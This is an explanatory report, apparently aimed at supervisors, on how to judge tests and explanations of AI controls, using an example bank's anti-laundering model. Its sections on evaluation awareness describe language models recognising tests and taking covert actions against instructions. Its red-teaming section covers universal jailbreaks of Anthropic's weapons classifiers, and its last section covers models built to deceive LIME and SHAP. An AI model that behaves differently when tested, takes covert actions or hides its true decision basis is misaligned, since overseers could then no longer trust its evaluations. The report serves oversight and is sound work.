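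Language models brought new versions of these problems. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 72 papers on language models and security they found at leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one of the nine pitfalls they looked for, and the papers discussed fewer than one in six of the pitfalls found in them. The most relevant pitfall here is leakage, in which a model is trained on the test cases or on data it would not have in practice. About 65% of the papers had or probably had leakage. Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, often without disclosing what it includes, so even an honest tester may be unable to rule leakage out. When Evertz and colleagues deliberately leaked 20% of a test set into a model's training, its F1 score rose by about 0.08 to 0.11.

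They also describe models that had learned the wrong thing altogether. These models scored highly on benchmarks for finding vulnerable code but could not tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version. A tester can check for this failure with matched pairs. For the example bank, each pair might be a real laundering payment and a harmless one with the same amount, country and account age.

All 72 papers had passed peer review. Vendors' tests seldom get that kind of scrutiny, although vendors do have customers who complain when a product fails. Commercial and academic test results may be inflated at different rates, but a supervisor has no good reason to assume that the commercial rate is lower.

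### Whether the labels are right

The labels in the example bank's records came from the old rules, so a test on those records can miss what the rules missed. Intervention causes a further problem, which also arises with self-driving cars. If a safety monitor makes a car brake and no accident follows, that does not show that the car needed to brake. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) explains that someone then has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, and that the answer depends on the simulation. A bank that blocks a suspicious payment has a similar problem, because it may never learn what the customer would have done with the money.

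Errors in the labels also limit the score that an accurate detector can get. Suppose a test contains 300 payments labelled as laundering, of which nine are harmless. A perfect detector would appear to miss nine, while one that flagged all 300 would get a clean result by repeating the labellers' mistakes. Perfect scores on data that people labelled by judgement therefore deserve some suspicion.

Labelling is expensive, so testers increasingly have language models do it. Evertz and colleagues found 14 papers that relied at least partly on such labels without checking them. If the example bank used one language model to label alerts and then tested another against those labels, a high score might show only that the two models made similar errors.

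An error record that does not separate misses from false alarms is about as uninformative as an accuracy figure, because the false alarms far outnumber the misses. Salako and Muhammad found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to be cautious.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the bank also has a system that screens payments against the sanctions list. The bank tests it on 300 payments to people on the list, and the system stops all of them. The true miss rate could still be above zero, because a system that misses one such payment in 500 will often stop all 300.

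To find out how high the miss rate could plausibly be, call it *p* and assume that the cases are independent. The chance of no misses in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 cases. If the true miss rate were above 1%, a clean run of 300 would happen less than 5% of the time.

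Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had begun to report operations with no deaths or complications. The paper described the rule as reliable for samples of more than 30. The next table applies it to laundering. The last column shows how long the example bank would take to receive that many laundering payments, at 200 a month.

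| Known cases, no misses | 95% upper limit on the miss rate | Time for the bank to receive that many |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | under a week |
| 300 | 1% | six weeks |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 15 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 12½ years |

To show a miss rate below one in 10,000, the bank would therefore have to collect and correctly label every laundering payment it receives for more than twelve years, and the model would have to catch them all. Harmless payments are much easier to find, but testing for false alarms also takes large samples. A model that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless payments could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 1%, which at this bank would mean about 10,000 false alerts a month.

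Most tests find some misses. If the sanctions system missed one case, the bank would need about 470 cases, rather than 300, to support the same 1% limit. For the model that flags 40 of 50 laundering payments, a standard 95% interval for the true detection rate runs from about 67% to 89%. A supervisor who wanted at least 75% could not tell from this test whether the model was good enough. If the model flagged 160 out of 200, four times as many cases, the interval would be about half as wide, from 74% to 85%.

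These calculations assume that each case is an independent trial. Suppose the tester had built the 300 laundering cases by writing 30 variations on each of ten known schemes. If the model tends to catch either all the variations on a scheme or none, the test is closer to ten trials than to 300, and the upper limit on the miss rate for new schemes rises from 1% to about 26%. A supervisor should ask how many different schemes a test covers, as well as how many cases.

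A clean result proves less if the bank might not hear about every test. A system with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-case test without a miss. If the vendor runs 14 such tests on fresh samples, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will be clean, and the vendor could then report only that one. Medical researchers register trials in advance partly for this reason, and a bank could ask a vendor to register its tests in a similar way.

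These upper limits correctly state what a test has ruled out, but they can mislead people who use them as estimates, and some statisticians object to relying on them at all. According to *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a cautious limit can backfire when used in a later decision, and it is better to be candid about everything one knows. Suppose the bank's old sanctions system missed three cases in 3,000, for an upper limit of about 0.26%, and the new one missed none in 300, for an upper limit of 1%. A supervisor who treated the limits as estimates would conclude that the new system was about four times worse, when the bank had only tested it on fewer cases.

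### Failures too rare to test for

Flight-control software may need a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. In 1993 the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, between failures. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for a failure would be 114 years. Finding and fixing faults during testing would not shorten the work enough, because the last few faults appear so rarely.

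Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that run slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 16 days. A payment model also qualifies, since it can score many old payments overnight. But Butler and Finelli also pointed out that somebody has to determine whether each answer is right. This is the main obstacle in testing for laundering, because there are few known cases to check the answers against.

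Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, conclude that an observer with no prior opinion who has watched a system run without failure for some time should give it a 50:50 chance of running for as long again before it fails. After 300 clean cases, there is roughly an even chance of at least one miss in the next 300. The observer can justify much more confidence than that only if they had good reasons to be that confident before the run began.

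A vendor's good record is only limited evidence about its next product. By a similar calculation, if a vendor's last eight products all met a demanding standard, an observer with no other information should give the ninth a 90% chance of meeting it. Even this assumes that the ninth product resembles the others, which is hard to establish for software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard for industrial control systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level but also recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way.

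Conservative Bayesian methods are a more recent attempt to deal with this. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a complete set of beliefs about the failure rate, called a prior, and updates it with test results. A complete prior is usually more detailed than anyone can defend. With conservative methods, the assessor states only a few beliefs, such as the probability that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, and then uses the least favourable prior that fits them.

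Cautious assumptions about a system's failure rate can greatly increase the number of clean test cases needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many clean cases would make an assessor about 99% sure that a system will handle its next 46 cases correctly. With a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, the assessor needs 4,602. If the assessor keeps only three broad statements from that prior and assumes the worst about the rest, the number rises to 46,861. One failure raises the totals to 9,229 and 52,320. Under some sets of starting beliefs, no number of clean cases would be enough after a single failure.

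Salako and Muhammad also cite earlier work showing that, after a fault is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume the fix changed nothing than to start counting again from zero. This matters for AI controls because a vendor can retrain a model on the cases it missed and then report a clean run. If that run uses the same cases, it provides almost no evidence that the control works.

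The conservative methods show how much of a claim rests on starting beliefs, so an assessor can look for evidence to support those beliefs. They do not remove the limit that the 1993 papers described. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, used these methods to combine road tests of self-driving cars with evidence from design and verification.

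Most AI controls face far less extreme requirements. The example bank's model misses 20% of laundering, and a few hundred good test cases can measure that rate fairly well. The limit matters more for a filter that stops people from getting help with weapons from an AI model, because a single miss could be very serious. If such a filter faced 10,000 dangerous requests a year, it could pass 300 test cases without a miss and still let 100 of those requests through.

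### Whether the tested system is the deployed one

A product's name often does not identify the system precisely enough. Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a published method for detecting hate speech, whose inventors had said only that it used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and ran it on three versions of the model. The detection rate was 82% with a version from June 2023, 41% with one from January 2024, and 62% with a newer release, GPT-4.1. The January version had higher precision than the June version, 96% against 87%, because it applied a stricter standard for what counted as hate. Both standards are defensible, but a firm that tested the June version and ran the January one would have lost half its detections without changing its own software.

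Compression can have a similar effect. Companies often compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely, so that it runs faster and more cheaply. When Evertz and colleagues attacked one small open model to make it reveal a secret, the attacks worked 18% of the time on the full version and 70% of the time on the most compressed one. The effect was uneven, and another model didn't show this pattern, so nobody can predict it without testing the version that the firm will run.

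Settings matter as much as versions. A vendor might measure an 80% detection rate at a setting that would give the example bank 20,000 alerts a month. The bank's investigators can handle only 5,000, so the bank raises the threshold for an alert, and the 80% no longer applies. Language models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a model that passed a test on short alert files may fail to process the last pages of a long one.

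Even with the same version and settings, a model can perform very differently on a similar task. *The Open-Box Fallacy*, a position paper, cites a field experiment in which AI made consultants better at many tasks but 19 percentage points less likely to solve one beyond the AI's abilities. The paper concludes that an authority should approve a particular use of a model rather than the model itself. A test report should therefore record the exact version, settings, instructions and task. If the vendor hosts the model and can update it without notice, the bank also needs a way to detect updates. Testers often load cases straight into the model, but this bypasses the data feeds, so it would have missed Metro Bank's fault.

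### Whether the system behaves the same when tested

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. Laboratories ran this test on rollers, following a published pattern of speeds. The software detected the test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. It ran the emissions controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratories' measurements were correct, but they did not show what the cars emitted on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust of cars driven on ordinary roads.

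Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but language models can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone programming them to. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which ones came from tests. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1.

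The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company scored highest, and all three companies have since released more capable ones. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites an earlier study in which the best model of its time scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, though that study used different records.

The measurement has weaknesses. About 11% of the variation in scores for real-use records came from which model produced the record, so a model may partly be responding to writing style. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. They therefore treat their scores as an upper bound on what models recognise by themselves, provided that the models answered honestly, which nobody has verified. The scores also don't show that any model acts on its ability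 to recognise a test.

Other work suggests that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. In experiments described in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), models took covert actions against their instructions less often when they reasoned explicitly about being in a test, and removing that reasoning could make covert actions more frequent. A test can also make a system look worse than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly in a simulation because its actions there have no consequences.

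Developers often check whether a model recognises tests by counting how often it mentions that it might be in one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a recent language model, compares this rate between safety tests and live traffic. The rates were similar except in the test of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. A supervisor of misuse controls would care most about that test. The report also warns that a model's failure to mention a test is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports this warning. In all six open models studied, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7.

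How much this matters depends on the control. The example bank's payment model is an ordinary classifier that uses amounts, dates and account histories. It cannot reason about whether it is being tested, although features that mark a case as artificial, such as an account with no history, could affect its output. The language model that closes alerts is more of a concern. Suppose it wrongly closes 5% of true alerts when the files look like a test and 25% in normal work. Based on the test, the bank would expect to lose eight true alerts a month, but it would actually lose 40.

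The bank has one advantage over those who test models for extreme dangers. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that some tests may be impossible to disguise, because they involve high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models outside tests. Closing alerts is routine work, so the bank can build its test from real alert files, in the usual format and through the usual system, and give the model few signs that it is being tested. The bank can then compare the share of alerts the model closes in the test with the share it closes among similar live alerts. A large gap would be a reason to distrust the test, though a small one would not prove that the model makes the same mistakes in both settings. An AI company testing a filter against requests for weapons has fewer real examples to use, so its tests are more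 likely to look artificial.

### Claims for which a test is enough

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, sort safety claims by whether behavioural tests can support them. They think tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during the test produces the same test results as a model without one. They think such claims require evidence from inside the model. They consider tests sufficient to show that a model has a certain capability, or that its bias or its robustness to specified conditions stays within stated bounds.

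Much of what a supervisor needs to know about an AI control is simple enough to establish with behavioural tests. A test on a few hundred well-chosen, correctly labelled recent cases can show that the example bank's model catches roughly 80% of known types of laundering among the bank's customers. This result applies only to the version tested, on the date of the test, and does not cover launderers who study the model and adapt.

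Comparing two systems takes even fewer cases if both are tested on the same ones. On 50 laundering payments like the bank's own, the new model would catch about 20 that the old rules miss, and the rules would catch about two that the model misses. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 8,000 tests. The bank could therefore be confident that the new model was better at catching these types of laundering long before it could measure either system's detection rate precisely.

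Tests provide the strongest evidence when they find a fault, because a few failures can disprove a broad claim. Starling's sanctions screening covered only part of the official list. Even if it had covered half, a test with ten names drawn at random from the full list would have exposed the gap 999 times out of 1,000.

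## Tests against opponents who adapt

The example bank's model flags 80% of laundering by people who have mostly not yet learned how it behaves. Once they learn, that figure can fall even if the model stays the same. Suppose the 200 laundering payments a month come from ten schemes of 20 payments each. The model catches every payment in eight schemes and none in the other two, for a total of 160. If half of the payments it now catches move to the two schemes it misses, it will catch 80 out of 200, or 40%, and if they all move, it will catch none.

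### Averages and worst cases

A detection rate is a weighted average. If *dᵢ* is the share of payments that the model catches in scheme *i*, and *wᵢ* is the share of laundering that uses that scheme, the overall detection rate is

*D* = Σ *wᵢdᵢ*

A test on past cases uses past values of *wᵢ*, but launderers choose the next ones. A launderer who knew every *dᵢ* would put all the weight on the smallest. The detection rate would then fall to the worst case, min *dᵢ*, which is zero in this example. A larger test would measure *D* more precisely but would not narrow the gap between *D* and the worst case.

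Real opponents seldom know that much, and some learn faster than others. A malware author can buy a detector and study it in private, and someone trying to misuse an AI model sees at once whether it refuses. A money launderer may never find out that a payment raised an alert, although a blocked payment or a closed account would reveal it. A silent payment monitor will therefore probably maintain an 80% detection rate for longer than a malware detector that anyone can buy.

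Opponents can also invent schemes that nobody has listed, so a supervisor cannot calculate the worst case from a table of known ones. Someone has to search for it, which red teams do by trying to get past a control as an opponent would. If they succeed, the worst case is at least as bad as what they found, but if they fail, the supervisor knows only that those people, with their time and knowledge, did not find a way. Defences that looked strong in earlier tests have often failed once testers adapted to them.

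### Anthropic's classifiers

Some of the most detailed published results concern Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, AI models that read users' requests and a chatbot's answers and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which about 183 active participants attacked a prototype for an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Participants knew the system's general design and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. To succeed fully, a method had to get answers to ten set questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports described a method that did this.

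The prototype also refused about 44% of all traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. Sharma and colleagues built another version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%, but they tested it with automatically generated attacks rather than thousands of hours of human effort. Their summary mentions the human testing and the low refusal rate within a few lines of each other, so a hurried reader could credit one system with both. A supervisor should ask for attack resistance and refusal rates measured on the same version, because a filter can always stop more attacks by refusing more requests of every kind.

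In February 2025 Anthropic opened a similar system to the public for a week. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The two tests took similar effort and had opposite results, though the questions and the system differed. Participants in the public test also had an automatic grader that showed whether each answer counted, which a real attacker would not have.

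Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested four later systems, offering maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted an attack as revealing a serious weakness if it got the system to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks in the reward programme | Live requests refused | Computing cost (oldest = 100) |
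|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single filter that reads requests and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage filter, but experts working outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Testers also found no universal jailbreaks for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours.

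The final system's rate of serious weaknesses is the lowest of the four, but it rests on a single discovery. If the system were as weak as the two-stage filter, and discoveries came at random, testers would find at most one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time. If it were as weak as the oldest design, they would still do so about 12% of the time. The evidence that the final system needs less computing is much stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds about 1% to computing requirements.

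### What to ask about an adversarial test

Before looking at the results, a supervisor should find out what the firm set out to show. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends a five-step process for AI developers, most of which also applies to banks. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessment, and then writes a justification that outsiders can criticise. A good requirement for a bank would name an opponent, such as a group with $50,000, three months and no help from bank staff, and say how much money that group must not be able to move. "The model must stop launderers" would be too vague. If the bank writes the requirement down before the test, it cannot choose an easier definition of success afterwards.

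The institute divides safeguards into those that prevent misuse by people who have access, those that keep people out, and those that keep the other two working over time. At the example bank, these might be the payment model, the checks on new customers and the process for retraining the model. An attacker has to get past the whole system, and any part can fail. Sharma and colleagues received one report that looked like a universal jailbreak, but they traced it to an error in the software around the classifier and did not count it against the classifier. That was reasonable for research on classifiers, but a supervisor should count it as a failure of the control, because a real attacker would have got the answers. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) also argues that testing the whole system against realistic threats should take priority over testing the model alone.

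The testers' skill can matter more than their number, as the two-stage filter showed. Calling a test "red teaming" does not establish how skilled the testers were, because practitioners use the term for many distinct kinds of test, as the think tank IAPS pointed out in its *Response to NIST RFI* (2024). IAPS recommended simulating adversaries who are persistent, highly motivated and well resourced. For a bank, the team might include former financial-crime investigators as well as machine-learning specialists.

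Total hours can also make a test look more thorough than it was, because a thousand people who each spend an hour may never get beyond the obvious attempts. Sharma and colleagues' estimate works out at about 26 hours per active tester. In the later tests, the one serious weakness in the final system took 30 hours to find, and the universal jailbreak for the single filter took 100. Testers paid a few thousand dollars may also stop well before a criminal who stands to make millions.

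The supervisor should also ask what the testers knew and whether they could change their approach after each failed attempt. If they had to submit all their attempts at once, the test was closer to an ordinary one on a fixed sample. Giving testers more information than a real opponent would have makes the test harder for the control to pass, and usually makes a clean result more valuable. The result is also less likely to be undermined if the design later leaks.

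Definitions of success vary. In its published test results, Anthropic called a jailbreak universal only if it produced answers to every set question, while FAR.AI, a research non-profit that compares AI models' safeguards, requires success on more than three quarters of the requests in a field. A method that answered eight questions out of ten would count for FAR.AI but not for Anthropic. The grading can also be the weak point. Sharma and colleagues, who reported Anthropic's test, found that their most successful testers mostly exploited the scoring method rather than defeating the filter.

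When testers get past the control, the firm should record what it changed and then let the same people try again, varying the attack as they choose. The report should also have an expiry date. A new model version, a changed alert threshold or a newly published method of attack should trigger at least a partial retest before that date. Cunningham and colleagues concluded from their own work that developers need regular human testing because they can otherwise fit a system too closely to a limited set of automated cases.

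Outside testers need the developer's cooperation for all of this. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the two companies might not give the AI Security Institute access to new models. A bank supervisor is in a stronger position because it can refuse to sign off unless independent testers get access.

### Two reports with the same headline

Suppose two vendors offer the example bank a new payment model. Each vendor's report is headlined "600 hours of red teaming found no reliable way past the model".

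| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 60 of its own staff, 10 hours each | Six outside specialists, 100 hours each |
| Knowledge | The product brochure | The design and the list of inputs |
| Feedback | None until the end | After every attempt |
| Reward | None | A fee, plus a bonus for success |
| "Reliable" means | 50 payments in a row with no alert | At least half of 50 payments with no alert |
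| Setting | 20,000 alerts a month | 5,000 alerts a month |
| Partial successes | Not reported | Four, with a retest after each fix |
| Date | 14 months ago, two versions back | Last month, current version |

The bank can learn almost nothing from Vendor A's result. The testers had no chance to learn from their mistakes. The test would have counted a method as a failure even if it got 49 out of 50 payments past the model. The test also used a setting that would give the bank four times as many alerts as its investigators can handle.

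The four partial successes in Vendor B's report are a good sign, even though they make it look worse at first, because they show that the testers could find weaknesses and that the vendor recorded them. But six testers have only so many ideas, the vendor paid them, and a method that gets 40% of payments through would be a serious problem for the bank even if it doesn't meet the definition of success. The bank could ask for each method's success rate and decide for itself what is tolerable.

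### Independent tests of security products

Buyers of security software have had independent tests for much longer than buyers of misuse filters. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a non-profit, publishes rules for these tests. In its early principles, AMTSO told testers to check that their malicious samples really were malicious and to be open about their methods, according to eWeek. Its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti Malware Solutions* (2019) sets out a procedure for testers and vendors, which the testing firm SE Labs describes as a way to be fair to vendors and transparent to customers. AMTSO noted in its *Whole Product Testing Guidelines* (2018) that many tests had looked only at detection rates.

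These rules help a supervisor trust that a test was honest, and they address wrong labels. But an honest test on a validated collection of malware still measures only the product's average performance on that collection. It does not measure how the product performs against new malware written to evade it.

MITRE, an American non-profit, runs evaluations in which its staff imitate the behaviour of known hacking groups against security products. This is more realistic than scanning a folder of files, but the groups' past behaviour limits what the testers try. MITRE works with the vendors during the exercise and does not rank them, but vendors often advertise their results as "100%". SecurityWeek reported that Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told customers not to trust such claims because the vendor has probably shown selected results, used settings too sensitive for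 normal work, or treated a learning exercise as a competition. According to SC Media, the 2025 round put more weight on protection and alert quality, which should make oversensitive settings less attractive.

Participation in the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations has fallen steeply. Techzine counted 30 vendors in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks stayed out of the 2025 round, mainly because of the staff time it required. SentinelOne wanted to put its product and engineering work first. Palo Alto Networks, which had reported 100% detection of techniques in the two previous rounds, also wanted its engineers and testers to work on other things. The objection is partly fair, since engineers who prepare for a test aren't improving the product. But by choosing which rounds to enter, vendors also decide which results their customers see. In *MITRE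 ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, Forrester defended independent evaluations because security products can be black boxes to their buyers.

If a vendor did not take part in a test, the bank needs another test of the product it uses, but the supervisor should not treat the vendor's absence as evidence that the product is weak. The security company Sophos, which took part in 2025, proposes a useful rule in its *Principles of Third-Party Testing*: published results should give the method and product settings, and name the vendors that declined to participate.

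### Raising the attacker's cost

Developers can reply that no control survives unlimited effort, so a supervisor who demands one that does will never approve anything. On this view, a control only has to make attacks difficult and be improved faster than successful attack methods spread.

The argument is a good one for crimes committed for profit. Suppose a launderer spends $30,000 to find a way past the bank's model and then earns $2,000 a day from it, breaking even after 15 days. If the bank closes the gap in ten days, the launderer loses $10,000, but if it takes 60 days, the launderer makes $90,000. If five launderers share the method, they earn $10,000 a day between them, so the bank would have to close the gap in less than three days to make the search a loss.

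Decent evidence suggests that some AI companies have made their models harder to jailbreak. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reported that the time the institute's testers took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. However, the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested, and several hours of skilled work would not deter a determined group.

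Costs also differ widely between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates what an attacker using FAR.AI's automated toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimates for four leading models ranged from $58 to more than $14,000, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest. These figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expert attackers who learned from earlier attempts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

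There is much less evidence of fast updating. Anthropic argued that in normal use it could have investigated suspicious users and updated its filters, but it deliberately left the filters unchanged during the public test, so the test did not measure how quickly it could respond. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests that developers keep watching for new attacks after launch, for example by paying outsiders to report jailbreaks, and change the safeguards if the estimated risk gets too high. To show that it updates its controls quickly, a bank would need dated records of when each successful method first appeared, when staff noticed it and when they blocked it, along with the number of accounts that used it before the fix. It would also need a retest showing that a small variation of the method did not work.

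Even good records would not support the argument for every control. A filter that blocks help with weapons may have to stop someone who doesn't care about profit and needs to succeed only once, so an update the next day would come too late. Raising the cost of laundering money at one bank may simply send launderers to another. The first bank can fairly call its control a success, but a supervisor responsible for both banks also has to ask how much laundering has moved.

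## Explanations of single decisions

Tests measure how often a control is right, but an examiner who opens one of the example bank's 5,000 alerts will also want to know why the model flagged that payment. Firms and vendors give three different kinds of answer, all of which they call explanations.

Some models are simple enough to read. If the bank's model were a list of ten rules, the examiner could look up which rule the payment had triggered. For a model too complicated to read, a separate method can produce a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the output made afterwards. A language model can also write reasons for its own decisions, such as a note in the file on why it closed an alert.

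*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute (FSI) at the Bank for International Settlements, distinguishes explainability from interpretability, two terms that people often use interchangeably. Explainability is the extent to which someone can explain to a person why a model produced its output. Interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand how the model's inner workings produced it. A readable model has both, while an opaque one can be explainable to some extent without being interpretable. NIST uses the terms the other way round, so an examiner should ask what a vendor means by "explainable".

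### One flagged payment, explained three ways

Suppose the bank's model scores payments from 0 to 100 and raises an alert at 70 or above. It gives 85 to a payment from a six-day-old account to a recipient abroad whom the customer has never paid before. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that only these two facts affect the score.

| Account | Recipient | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 5 |
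| Six days old | Typical | 25 |
| Typical | New and abroad | 15 |
| Six days old | New and abroad | 85 |

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the score among the inputs. It starts from a typical payment and switches in the actual inputs one at a time. The new account raises the score by 20 points if it is switched in before the recipient, but by 70 if it is switched in after. SHAP assigns it the average, 45, and assigns the recipient the average of 10 and 60, which is 35. Together they account for the 80 points between this payment and a typical one. With hundreds of inputs there are too many orders to try, so the software uses a sample. A reader who sees "account age: 45 points" could easily miss that an otherwise typical payment with a new account scores only 25, far below the alert threshold.

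LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the payment, scores them with the model *f*, and fits a simple formula *g* to the scores. It looks for the formula that minimises

Σ π(*x′*) [*f*(*x′*) − *g*(*x′*)]² + Ω(*g*)

Here π gives more weight to copies *x′* that are closer to the original payment, and Ω penalises complicated formulas. The resulting formula might lower the score by two points for each extra day of account age. That rate is only accurate near the original payment. For a year-old account, the formula gives a score of about −630.

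A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the output. In this case, the model would not have raised an alert if the account had been 14 days old. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think such explanations suit ordinary consumers, for example people asking why a bank refused them a mortgage. But a launderer could learn from this one to wait eight days, so the bank has to be careful about who sees it.

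### From a sensible explanation to a working control

New accounts that send money abroad are a familiar sign of laundering, so the examiner will probably find all three explanations sensible. But 4,840 of the 5,000 alerts are false, and some of those will be for people who have just moved to the country and are sending their first wages home. The explanations for those alerts look just as sensible. Nobody asks for explanations of the 40 laundering payments the model missed, because nobody knows which they are. The bank could therefore produce 5,000 sensible explanations even if the model caught only 8% of laundering instead of 80%.

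This would be true even if every explanation were accurate. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limits that add to the problem. Explanations may misrepresent how the model decided, they may change drastically after a small change in the input, and they may not hold for a wider population. There is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete, and a misleading explanation can look plausible. The last two limits are especially troublesome together, because without such a measure a reader can judge an explanation by little except its plausibility.

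*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that a plausible explanation of a model's decision can be unreliable. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model. The vendor of a baggage scanner might use one to show that its model had responded to the knife in a bag. The researchers replaced the learned weights of trained image models with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what the models had learned. A map that explains a model should then change. Maps from Gradients and GradCAM did change, but those from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. Such a map could highlight the knife simply because a knife has clear edges.

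"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also tested models trained on shuffled labels, which could therefore do no better than guess on new images. Guided BackProp still highlighted plausible parts of the picture.

*Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites later work showing that the results of the random-weights test depend on the data, so nobody should rely on it alone to compare methods. Researchers still use it, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). A supervisor could ask the example bank to run a similar test by training a copy of the payment model on shuffled labels and running SHAP on both models. If investigators find the copy's explanations just as convincing, their approval of the original model's explanations is very weak evidence.

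A dishonest developer can go further and build a model whose explanations look harmless. LIME and SHAP both work by feeding a model altered cases, many of which look unlike any real case, such as a six-day-old account with three years of transactions. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, trained a detector to recognise these artificial cases and built it into their models. The models used only race or gender to decide real cases, and switched to an innocuous feature for artificial ones. In data on 6,172 criminal defendants, LIME ranked the innocuous feature first for every test case, and SHAP failed to rank race first in 84% of them. On real cases, the model built to fool LIME always made the same decision as an openly racist model, and the one built to fool SHAP did so 91% of the time.

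A model can detect that it is being tested and behave differently, as Volkswagen's emissions software did. A payment model could flag people by nationality on real payments but use account age on the artificial inputs that the explanation tool SHAP generates, so SHAP's explanation would point to account age. An examiner could avoid this by using only real payments and comparing alert rates for customers of different nationalities whose payments are otherwise alike.

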